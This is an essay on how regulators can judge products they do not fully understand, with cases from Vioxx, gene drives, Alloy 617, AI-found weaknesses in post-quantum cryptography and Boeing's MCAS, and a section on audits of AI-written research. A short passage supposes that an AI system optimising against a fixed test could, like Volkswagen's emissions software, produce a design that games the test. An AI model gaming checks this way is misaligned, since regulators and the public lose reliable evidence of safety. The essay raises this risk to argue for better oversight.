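Rofecoxib shows that a drug's serious harms can become clear only after its release, even when scientists understand the drug fairly well. Merck sold it as Vioxx, a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones. About 5,000 people had taken it in trials when the FDA approved it in May 1999. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis found several times as many heart attacks among those on rofecoxib as among those on naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. Other scientists had already warned that drugs like rofecoxib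 might cause clots, because they suppress a substance that prevents clotting but not one that promotes it.

Both explanations were plausible, and the trial had no placebo group to show which was right. In a later trial that did have one, 46 of the 1,287 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack, a stroke or another problem caused by a clot, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after it had been on the market for more than five years and roughly 80 million people had taken it. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States alone.

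The harm was hard to see because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so when a patient had one, the doctor had little reason to suspect a painkiller. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year and a drug raises this to 2%, a trial needs about 2,300 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Doctors are much more likely to notice something unusual, such as the limb defects that thalidomide caused, but even that took years.

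In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system, now called Sentinel, that searches health records for such patterns. At the event rates in the later rofecoxib trial, 100,000 users would have about 375 clotting problems in three months, and 100,000 similar non-users about 195. Chance would be very unlikely to produce a difference that large. However, doctors choose who gets a new painkiller, so investigators have to guess how its users differ from other patients and adjust for that. The extra events in the trial became clear only after about 18 months, so an early search of the records might have found a much smaller difference.

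Monitoring doesn't require knowledge of the drug's mechanism, so it would work for an unexplained drug too. An agency can also limit the harm by increasing the number of users in steps. Suppose it allows ten times as many users at each stage, provided nobody in the previous stage suffered a particular serious harm. If 3,000 people have taken the drug safely, the true risk is probably below one in 1,000, so the next 30,000 users should suffer at most about 30 cases, and the same limit applies at every later stage.

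The limit holds only if each stage lasts long enough for the harm to appear and for people to recognise it. If a cancer takes ten years to grow and each stage lasts one year, the number of users will have increased many times over before doctors see the first case. The agency can wait ten years between stages, which delays any benefit, or accept the risk. Someone who understood how the drug might cause cancer could shorten the wait by looking for early signs, such as DNA damage.

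### Products that nobody can recall

Staged release depends on keeping each stage at its planned size and stopping if something goes wrong, and neither is possible with an organism that spreads by itself. A gene drive is a genetic change that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so an animal with one copy passes it to nearly all its offspring instead of half. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

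If a gene drive works perfectly and does not harm its carriers, a mosquito lacks the change only if both copies of the gene it inherits lack it. If mating is random, the share of unchanged copies is therefore squared each generation. Starting from 99.9%, it falls to about 99.8%, then 99.6%, and is below 0.1% after 13 generations, which mosquitoes can complete in about a year. Real drives would be slower, and insects can evolve resistance to them, but the calculation shows why a small release spreads. By the time anyone had measured a slow harm to other species, most of the population could carry the change.

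Researchers can test in cages first and then on an island, but physical barriers can fail for reasons nobody anticipated. In 1995 Australian scientists were testing a virus against wild rabbits in a quarantine area on Wardang Island, off South Australia. The virus escaped to the mainland, probably on flying insects, and killed millions of rabbits. The escape was less disastrous than it might have been, because the government had hoped to release the virus eventually. But the scientists knew too little about what could carry the virus, even though they knew a good deal about how it affected rabbits.

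Staged release can also miss the harm from persistent chemicals, even though they don't multiply. The early stages may be too small to show any harm, as with chlorofluorocarbons. Waiting until the harm is measurable means it will continue for decades, even after production ends. If a gas lasts 100 years on average, 82% of what is in the air when production ends will still be there 20 years later.

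For products like these, an agency must require either a prediction that its own experts can check or a reversible design. Some scientists have proposed gene drives that would die out after a set number of generations, and they could test that feature in cages without first understanding everything else about the insect. But evolution might remove the limit after release, and ruling that out would again require theory. If neither a checkable prediction nor a reliable limit is available, refusal is probably the right default, though it can mean forgoing a way to prevent deaths from malaria, which still kills about 600,000 people a year.

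## Writing standards for a new kind of technology

Regulatory staff reviewing a single reactor can ask questions about that reactor. People who write a standard have to decide what every later product of the type must achieve, including products nobody has designed yet. They need to know which properties matter across the class, and a mistake can go unnoticed until someone builds something the writers did not imagine.

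Britain's lifeboat rules of 1894 failed in this way. They set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage and required 16 for every ship of 10,000 tons or more. The largest liners at the time were about 13,000 tons. The Titanic, which sailed in 1912, was over 46,000. It carried 20 boats, more than the rules required, but they had room for only 1,178 of the roughly 2,200 people on board.

### Setting a result or setting a design

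The tonnage table was a prescriptive rule, which specifies what to build. A rule that required a seat for every person would have suited a ship of any size, and would have been closer to a performance-based rule, which sets the result and leaves the choice of design open.

Some American reactor rules suit only certain designs, while others suit any reactor. Most reactors hold their fuel in zirconium tubes, and the rules say that these tubes must stay below 2,200 °F (1,204 °C) if the reactor loses its coolant. The officials who chose that number in the 1970s had to know that hot zirconium reacts with steam and turns brittle. The limit is useless for reactors that dissolve their fuel in molten salt, because they have no tubes. Another rule says that a serious accident must not expose someone at the edge of the site to more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) of radiation in any two hours. The officials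 who wrote it had to know what radiation does to people, but not how zirconium behaves, and the limit makes sense for any reactor.

Performance-based rules therefore seem well suited to the science-only proposal. Humans would state the result they want, and the AI system could reach it by any route. Somebody would still have to show that a design complies. A company can't cause a meltdown to measure the radiation dose at the site boundary, so it has to calculate the dose, and the calculation depends on a theory of how the reactor behaves.

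In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed building rules with a code that specified results, such as keeping out water that could cause damage. Builders took up new wall systems, often with flat cladding, no eaves and untreated timber frames. Water got in behind the cladding, could not drain or dry out, and rotted the frames. A 2009 estimate put the number of affected homes at about 42,000 and the cost at NZ$11.3 billion. The code required the right result, but the local officials who approved the plans had no good way to tell whether a new kind of wall would still be dry in 15 years.

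Companies can also game a performance test. In 2015 US officials accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an official emissions test. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an AI system that searches for designs that pass a fixed test could produce a similar flaw without anyone intending it.

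The two kinds of rule also divide work and responsibility differently. Under a prescriptive rule, the company shows that it followed the requirements, an inspector can check by counting lifeboats, and the government is responsible if the requirements are bad. Under a performance-based rule, the company has to produce evidence that it meets the standard, and the agency needs staff who can judge that evidence. Small firms often prefer prescriptive rules because they can't afford the analysis. The government may end up responsible even under a performance-based rule. Many of the New Zealand builders had closed their companies by the time owners sued, and local councils paid much of the cost.

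For an unfamiliar technology, the right mix of performance-based and prescriptive rules probably depends on how soon the results can be measured. If a test can measure them before sale, as with the strength of a beam, a performance-based rule requires little understanding of how the technology works. If the results appear only after decades, drafters may do better to prescribe something they already understand, such as a steel backup for an unexplained alloy.

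### Twelve years for one alloy

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code that lists the metals designers may use in high-temperature reactors and the stress each can bear. In 2019 ASME added Alloy 617, made mainly of nickel, chromium, cobalt and molybdenum, to the five metals already listed. It was the first addition in about 30 years. Idaho National Laboratory led the work behind the approval, with two other national laboratories and partners abroad. The work took 12 years and cost the US Department of Energy about $15 million.

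Manufacturers had sold the metal since the 1970s, and an ASME group had drafted rules for it in the 1980s before interest in very hot reactors faded. The team spent most of its 12 years gathering evidence. Engineers stretched specimens, held them under load at high temperature until they broke, and bent them back and forth, using plain metal and welds from several batches.

The approved rules allow Alloy 617 at up to 950 °C for up to 100,000 hours (about 11 years). Engineers usually accept predictions only up to three to five times the length of their longest tests, so that limit requires tests of roughly 2.3 to 3.8 years. Approving the alloy for a reactor's full 60 years at that temperature would require tests of 12 to 20 years. A designer who wants to use the alloy at 950 °C therefore has to plan to replace the part during the reactor's life.

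The team also had to change the code's method of calculation. The older rules were meant to cover metals in general, but they assume that a loaded metal's immediate stretch and its slow creep are separate effects that can be added up. In Alloy 617 above about 650 °C, the two can't be clearly separated, so the sum means little. The team could replace the method because they understood why it failed. If an alloy deformed in a way nobody had described, they might not notice that the old method didn't apply.

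This process didn't require a theory of why Alloy 617 is strong, but the people who ran it used a lot of metallurgy to keep the testing manageable. The specification allows 20% to 24% chromium and 10% to 15% cobalt, with ranges or limits for the other ingredients, and a mill may sell any mixture within them. If ten ingredients can each be high or low, there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) extreme mixtures. The team tested only a handful of batches because metallurgists had good reason to think the rest would behave similarly. For an AI-designed alloy that nobody understood, a committee could set much narrower ranges, which would cost the manufacturer money but require no theory.

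### Whether AI origin should matter

Regulators could instead write special rules for anything an AI system designed, but so far they have mostly declined to. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance covers AI models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality, but not the use of AI in drug discovery. The FDA expects more proof of a model's reliability when the model has more influence on a decision and when a mistake would do more harm. In one example, a model alone decides which patients taking a drug with a life-threatening side effect can go home without 24 hours of monitoring. That model would need very thorough testing. Even final FDA guidance does not legally bind companies.

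In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency published ten joint principles for AI in drug development, covering its use from early research to monitoring after sale. The agencies ask companies to define what the AI is for, document its data, match their checks to the risk and keep checking as the system changes. The principles do not create a separate approval route for a molecule that an AI designed.

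Governments have argued over the same choice for gene-edited crops. Rules can be based on the product, meaning the plant's traits, or on the process, meaning how the breeder made it. Canada reviews plants with new traits regardless of the method used, and has reviewed herbicide-tolerant crops that breeders made with chemical mutation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that gene-edited plants fall under the law on genetically modified organisms, while plants bred with older methods of mutation, such as radiation, remain exempt. Under that ruling, two plants with the same DNA change could face very different rules. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to exempt many edited plants from most of the law's requirements if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes.

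Knowing how a product was made can help a reviewer decide where to look for problems, although product-based rules seem fairer, since a molecule has the same effects whoever thought of it. In 2019 FDA scientists examined the DNA of cattle that a company had gene-edited to be hornless. They found bacterial DNA that the company had missed, including genes for antibiotic resistance, which had come from the material used to deliver the edit. A reviewer who considered only the lack of horns would have had no reason to search for bacterial genes.

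Regulators would do better to base stricter rules on what the designer searched for and whether any human can explain the result than on whether AI designed the product. For example, if an AI system optimised a molecule against a particular laboratory test, the agency could give that test little weight and order one that the system had not used. People already disagree about which drugs count as "designed by AI", and a rule based on that label would penalise rentosertib, whose mechanism any pharmacologist can follow, but miss an inexplicable compound that a person found by luck.

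### A weakness in HAWK

Cryptography was the first field in which a standards body had to deal with this sort of science in earnest. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chooses the methods that much of the world uses to protect data. One of these methods is the digital signature, which lets a computer confirm who sent a message and that nobody altered it. A large quantum computer could forge most of today's signatures, so NIST has run open competitions for replacements, in which teams publish their designs and others try to break them.

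NIST had planned for failures. When it released its first three post-quantum standards in 2024, it made one signature method the main choice and another, based on different mathematics, the backup. FedScoop's *NIST releases three encryption standards to prepare for future quantum attacks* reported that NIST's director promised more backups in case of unforeseen advances. By May 2026, nine further signature designs were still under consideration, according to *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026). HAWK was the only one based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

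HAWK had survived two years of expert review when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a weakness in it, after about 60 hours of work and at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert on lattices and mostly advised it on organising its work. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company told HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July, the company published the result and posted it to NIST's public mailing list.

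HAWK's authors had helped to verify the attack before then, and the cryptographer Daniel Apon replied on the list within hours that his own check gave the same result, according to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026). According to the newsletter of qtonicquantum, a security vendor, HAWK was withdrawn about 17 hours after the public post, though its authors had already had weeks to study the mathematics. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* still lists HAWK, with a note that its team has withdrawn it.

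Nobody could have used the attack to forge a signature at HAWK's larger key sizes. But restoring the intended security would have meant doubling the size of its keys, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. No product depended on the scheme, so dropping it caused little disruption.

The process worked as NIST intended, but people trust NIST's adopted standards largely because experts have attacked them for years without success, and HAWK had passed the same kind of test. NIST had asked researchers in its report to look harder at the assumption that failed. A second, weaker attack also appeared on the mailing list, and its author attributed it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Years of unsuccessful human attacks are now weaker evidence of security than they were, at least until AI systems have also tried to break the same schemes.

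### Why experts could check it so quickly

Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and the attack on the HAWK signature scheme was very easy to check. Anthropic's program took two public keys for the smallest version of the scheme and produced working secret keys within hours. Anyone can see that such a program works without following the mathematics behind it. The claims about larger keys needed mathematical review because no computer could run the attack at those sizes.

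Another result Anthropic published the same day shows how much the demonstration mattered. Claude spent a week improving an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The attack is far too big to run, so two researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck.

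Cryptographers on the mailing list raised the same concern almost immediately. Markku-Juhani Saarinen argued that AI-assisted attacks should always come with a machine-checkable proof or a working demonstration on a smaller target. Apon wanted a common standard for judging AI-made claims, to keep doubtful ones from overwhelming reviewers. Both proposals put the work of checking on whoever makes the claim, much as drug law puts the burden of proof on the company.

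Even a mistaken human claim can occupy experts for days. In April 2024, Yilei Chen announced a quantum attack on lattice problems, and experts needed eight days to find the error, according to TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography*. Experts can manage a few such papers a year, but they could not manage hundreds unless most came with proofs that a computer could check.

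### Two weeks with the lattice results

The next case concerned standards that NIST had already adopted. On 16 November 2026 Anthropic showed several cryptographers new lattice results that an unreleased Claude model had found. Two of NIST's post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient. One result was a quantum algorithm that solves some related problems much faster than any earlier method for very large keys.

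These cryptographers and others formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers from universities and industry who serve in a personal capacity. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* dates their first assessment to 30 November, two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure. Anthropic released its four papers that day. It had also shared drafts with the US government.

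According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the papers included proofs of their main claims in Lean, the language also used to certify the Riemann proof. Reviewers could therefore spend less time checking the algebra and more on what the results meant. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a formally verified proof does not settle the security implications people draw from it.

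For the lattice papers, people had to settle at least three things that no proof-checker could. The first was how the new method compared with older attacks at the key sizes in actual use. It was far worse, and the panel found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a 302-digit number, would not be nearly enough to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The second was a guess about whether someone would improve the method, and the panel expects improvements soon. The third was what to advise people who were already replacing their encryption.

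The panel told organisations to keep moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also recommended choosing the highest security level that each application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics. Systems should be easy to update so that owners can quickly replace an algorithm that fails. The panel asked NIST to standardise more varied designs, even if they are less efficient.

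This advice is useful because a bank can follow it without knowing which method will fail. If the bank combines two unrelated schemes, it stays safe as long as one of them remains unbroken. It has to believe that a single discovery is unlikely to break both, but it doesn't need to predict how such a discovery would work.

The panel also asked AI companies to report what they had attacked without success and how much effort they had spent (quoted in thezvi, *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*). No one has proved that lattice encryption is secure, so failed attacks are much of the evidence that it is. If a company publishes only its successes, outsiders can't tell whether the other encryption methods are strong or whether nobody tried to break them.

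On 3 December NIST said it had reviewed the research and still had confidence in its post-quantum standards. It also promised a faster timetable for retiring the older quantum-vulnerable standards, though Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* notes that NIST gave no new dates.

### The alarm before publication

The experts stayed calm, but many other people did not, because for several days they knew something was coming but not what. By 28 November people online were speculating that an AI company had broken the encryption behind banking. Early the next morning Steve Weis, a security researcher at Anthropic, posted a link to the new panel's website, which listed famous cryptographers and promised a statement. The post had more than 1.9 million views by midday, according to The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing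 cryptographic breaks* (2026). Weis then wrote that it was not an announcement.

The website did not explain how the group would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority, according to The Free Press Journal's *'Not An Anthropic Group'*. Hours before the papers came out, two members of Congress asked for a classified briefing, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. The cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who had seen a draft, assured people on his own initiative that Bitcoin was safe. Afterwards he asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me" (quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026)).

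Knodel finds it ironic that announcing a group meant to give measured advice helped start the panic. A sentence on the website saying that the result threatened no system in use would probably have prevented much of the panic. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had written on 27 November that the coming breakthrough would not endanger deployed systems, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026), but this reached far fewer people than the rumours did.

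Some of the fear turned out to have a basis. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They said the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government first and are withholding the methods. Secrecy is easy to defend here, because publishing an attack on a system in use would help criminals before anyone could replace the system. But it also prevents the open checking that worked so well for HAWK, so the public has to rely on the companies and on officials who have seen the evidence.

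### Why drugs and reactors are harder

In both public cases, the AI system found a flaw in something humans had designed. One working attack is enough to show that a scheme is weaker than its designers believed. But to approve a drug, an agency needs confidence that no serious flaw remains, and no single demonstration can provide that. The nearest equivalent in cryptography would be NIST adopting an AI-designed cipher, which it would presumably do only after researchers had spent years trying to break it.

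A cipher is also fully defined by its mathematical specification. HAWK's specification contains everything needed to determine whether the HAWK attack works, so a computer in any country can repeat the test in hours. But a drug's specification doesn't describe the patient's liver, and a reactor's drawings don't show how its steel will age.

Specialists could also see at once how Claude's attack on HAWK fit into existing research, because it supplied a missing piece for a method that two human researchers had published in 2025. Owners can replace a faulty algorithm with a software update, at least in well-designed systems, but they can't replace a reactor vessel that easily. The 100,000-hour limit on Alloy 617 helps a little, because it forces designers to plan for replacing parts made from the alloy.

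Other standards bodies could still follow NIST's practice of inviting attacks on a proposed standard before adopting it. ASME could publish the draft composition limits for a new alloy and ask rival AI systems to find the worst mixture those limits allow. A laboratory could then cast that mixture and test how soon it breaks. The engineers would not need to understand how the systems chose it. But if it lasted as long as other mixtures within the limits, the test would show only that these systems had failed to find a bad one.

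## Reviewing a safety argument written by someone who knows more

A company that applies for approval nearly always knows more about its product than the officials who review it. Its scientists may have spent ten years on one drug, while a reviewer has less than a year and other applications to read. Agencies still catch many bad products, partly because they know the science, but mostly because they decide what the company has to show and set the penalties for hiding something.

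### Why a test is worth more than a promise

Suppose half the drugs companies want to sell are safe, and approval is worth $500 million to a company whether or not its drug is safe. Every company will then tell the agency that its drug is safe, so after hearing the claim, the agency should still put the chance that the drug is safe at one half. The company's expertise makes no difference, because the company would say the same thing if it knew the drug was dangerous.

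Now suppose the agency requires a $100 million trial that 90% of safe drugs and 10% of dangerous drugs pass. A drug that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. The cost of the trial also discourages companies from submitting dangerous drugs. A company that knows its drug is safe expects to gain $350 million by running the trial, while one that knows its drug is dangerous expects to lose $50 million and is better off not applying.

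This works only if the agency sees every attempt. If trials were cheap and secret, a company could run 20 and submit only one that went well. A dangerous drug would have an 88% chance of passing at least one.

Liability can also make an application informative. Suppose there is no trial, but a company must pay $1 billion if its drug turns out to be dangerous. A company that puts the chance of this at 10% expects to pay $100 million and applies. One that puts it at 80% expects to pay $800 million, which is more than approval is worth, so it does not apply. An application is therefore evidence that the company thinks the risk is low. This works only if the company has a fair idea of the risk and can pay. If the owners have taken out the profits and left only $200 million in the firm, it can pay no more than that, and the $1 billion liability is much less of a deterrent.

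*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes drug regulation as combining required tests with a veto. Companies test more than they otherwise would because the agency's standard is usually higher than their own. They also earn more from new drugs than from old ones, so even a profitable company wants the agency to trust its next application.

According to Carpenter and Ezell, the system depends on officials being able to identify the product and the firm, see that tests are taking place, and know most of what could go wrong. Drug reviewers, for example, know to look for liver damage and have good ways to measure it. A clinical trial, which involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, is also much harder to hide than a thousand computer simulations.

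### How reviewers check an expert's evidence

The FDA requires companies to submit data on individual patients, so its statisticians can redo the analysis. A second analysis can reverse the first, as it did for the antidepressant paroxetine. In 2001 researchers reported that the drug had worked in a trial of depressed teenagers and was generally well tolerated. In 2015 an independent group reanalysed the original data and found no benefit over placebo and more harm, including suicidal behaviour. The company had recorded some of that behaviour as "emotional lability". The group could discover this by reading patients' records, without a theory of how paroxetine affects the brain.

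Re-analysis can't correct wrong data, so agencies also ask for a second trial or run their own tests, as the NRC did for the AP600 reactor. They can also listen to experts who would gain if the application failed. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in 1986 that competition between interested parties can help even a fairly unsophisticated decision-maker. If a rival company knows about a flaw and can demonstrate it, officials don't have to find it themselves. This helps little if the rival can't see the data or if only the applicant's staff could recognise the flaw.

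An agency's power to refuse also gives companies a reason to disclose. If officials assume the worst whenever a result is missing, companies with good results will show them, and a missing result will suggest a bad one. However, officials can draw this conclusion only if they know the company ran the test, so penalties for concealment are mainly useful for tests they don't know about.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS

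American aviation had all of these safeguards in some form, but they failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave this plane larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). A sensor measured the angle at which the wings met the oncoming air. When the measured angle was too steep, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. The plane had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

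In October 2018 a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane hit the sea. The same fault had occurred on the plane's previous flight, when a third pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. That crew did not record using the switches, so the next crew didn't know about them. In March 2019 another false reading triggered MCAS four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 346 people, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

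MCAS had originally been a fairly mild system for certain high-speed turns. In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a redesign that let it move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who approved this had not heard about the redesign. American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* quotes a government investigation's finding that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change but key certification engineers did not. Boeing had not submitted certification documents describing it.

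The FAA also relied on people inside Boeing. Under a programme of delegated certification, it authorised some of the company's employees to check designs on its behalf. These authorised representatives were supposed to act in the FAA's interest, but they still worked for Boeing. The House investigators and the government investigation show how widely the relevant knowledge was scattered:

| Fact about MCAS | Some who knew | Some who did not |
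| --- | --- | --- |
| The redesign made it more powerful | Boeing's managers, FAA flight-test staff | Key FAA certification engineers, the FAA officials who approved pilot training |
| It relied on one sensor | Boeing engineers, including a representative who questioned it in 2015 | Boeing's chief project engineer when he approved the redesign |
| It could activate repeatedly | Boeing engineers who discussed it after a test flight in June 2016 | The chief project engineer when he approved the redesign |
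| A test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when it activated wrongly | Boeing engineers, at least four authorised representatives | The chief project engineer when he approved the redesign and, as far as investigators could tell, the FAA |

The fact in the last row came from a simulator session in 2012. The pilot described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but no rule required the company to report it to the FAA.

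Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS. It wanted pilots of earlier 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Boeing would have owed Southwest Airlines at least $1 million per plane under their contract if the FAA had required such training, and Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed with the plan.

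### What went wrong

The official inquiries agreed on much of this but stressed different things. The House investigators blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". The Joint Authorities Technical Review, conducted by NASA and aviation authorities from ten countries and regions, was more technical. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Boeing's documents on the system were extensive but fragmented, and the FAA had too few experienced specialists. The reviewers thought delegation could be safe if the FAA supervised it properly.

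The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA seems to have failed mainly because Boeing did not disclose enough, and Boeing's incentives explain much of its silence. A lack of scientific understanding explains very little of the failure. Any aircraft engineer can see that software that relies on one sensor may misbehave when the sensor breaks, and FAA staff could have understood the simulator result in a few minutes if Boeing had shown it to them. A better-staffed FAA might have asked the right questions even without that disclosure.

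But disclosure to the FAA would not have solved the whole problem, because Boeing's own decision-makers didn't have all the facts either. The chief project engineer said he relied on the advice of the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Boeing had a financial reason to avoid a disaster, since the crashes led to direct costs of roughly $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on training. But liability does little to deter a company from a risk its managers haven't noticed. The cost of training was obvious, while the risk of a crash was clear only to someone who put several facts together.

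The penalties for concealment were also slow and uncertain. In January 2021 the Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA group that evaluated the plane (*Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy*, 2021). Boeing avoided prosecution by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion. Most of this was compensation for airlines, and $243.6 million was a criminal fine, according to AVweb's *Boeing Agrees to Pay $2.5 Billion In DOJ Settlement*. The fine was smaller than the $391 million Boeing could have owed Southwest if the airline had used all its options.

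In 2024 prosecutors decided Boeing had broken the agreement. The company agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the government dropped the charge in return for another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation and safety spending, as WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports. The judge thought this deal did not hold Boeing properly accountable, but he approved the dismissal because he believed he had no power to block it. An appeals court upheld his decision in March 2026, according to Reuters' *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

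Requiring better tests would not be enough if the company could influence them. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The FAA ran these tests after the crashes, when it was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

### How much a reviewer has to know

FAA engineers didn't need to know how to design MCAS to ask what would happen if the sensor failed, but they did need to know enough about aircraft to think of the question. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this middle level of knowledge "interactional expertise", which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* explains as fluency in the language of a field without the ability to do its work.

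Collins tested the idea on himself. He had been interviewing physicists who search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space, since 1972, but he had never done such research. *Faking it for physicists* (2006) describes the test. An expert set seven questions about the subject, and Collins answered them in writing. Nine researchers in the field then compared his answers with those of a gravitational-wave physicist, without knowing who had written which. Seven could not tell which answers were the physicist's, and two chose Collins's.

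*An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a harder version that Collins took later, with eight technical questions. His marks were similar to those of the gravitational-wave physicists who took it and clearly better than those of the other physicists and sociologists. Collins also marked the answers, and the marks he gave were much closer to those given by the gravitational-wave physicists than to anyone else's. This result is more relevant to a regulator, whose job is to judge other people's answers.

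The tests suggest that a good reviewer need not be a practising scientist, although they involved one unusually dedicated man. Collins had been talking to the physicists for more than 30 years before his first test. Eight written answers are also much easier to judge than a safety file of several thousand pages, especially if someone has left things out of it. Collins (2016) argues in *Studies of Expertise and Experience* that people acquire expertise by spending time in a community of experts. If no human understands an AI system's theory, an official has no such community to join. The official could still become fluent in related human fields, such as toxicology or metallurgy, and in testing methods.

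### Choosing between experts

Officials who can't judge an argument directly may still be able to judge the person making it. In 2001 the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, qualified people's appraisals of the two experts, signs of bias, and track records. Most of these lose much of their value when there is no human expert to consult.

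A novice who can't follow the experts' arguments may notice that one of them answers objections while the other avoids them. Goldman saw this as an indirect sign of expertise, and a weak one, because a skilled debater can look convincing while being wrong. The sign would be even weaker with an AI system that writes fluent answers to every objection.

Agreement from other experts is evidence only if they think at least partly for themselves. Goldman pointed out that followers who simply repeat a guru's opinion add nothing to it. Agreement among a hundred copies of one AI model similarly adds little. Models from different companies give better evidence, but they may have learned the same mistakes from the same data.

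Credentials normally depend on people who know the field, so they would be hard to award for science that no human understands. Looking for bias is still useful. As Kumar and Garrabrant argued, an AI system that has no information about how to win approval is less likely to shape a design to please its reviewers. But the company can reintroduce bias when it chooses what to submit, for example by having the system produce 1,000 safety arguments and picking the one that its lawyers find most persuasive.

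Track records remain the most usable evidence for judging someone who knows more. In Goldman's example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse far in advance, but anyone can see on the day whether it happens. Eulig's check, which tests an AI system's explanation against a new prediction, works the same way. If two AI systems disagree, officials can order the experiment for which their predictions differ most.

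AI systems also have an advantage over human experts here, because an agency can give one system hundreds of past cases whose results it has never seen. But a good record on common side effects is weak evidence about rare ones, and a company may replace the system with a new version before the old one has much of a record.

### Testing whether the approver understands

Boeing's chief project engineer approved a redesign without knowing three important facts about it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a way to catch this kind of failure in companies that build advanced AI. These companies increasingly use AI to write their code and run their experiments, so the staff who approve the work may not know what is in it.

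In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose an important piece of work and study it. They call in the people responsible at short notice, leaving little time to cram. In a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, the staff must explain without AI help how the work was designed, what it does and how it can fail. No one person has to know everything, but someone in the room must be able to answer on each key point. If the team fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that they understand it.

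A company could audit a random sample of its projects instead of all of them. If a quarter of the projects were ones that staff could not explain, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such project. If the share were 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that human review is weakening. They examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for other changes.

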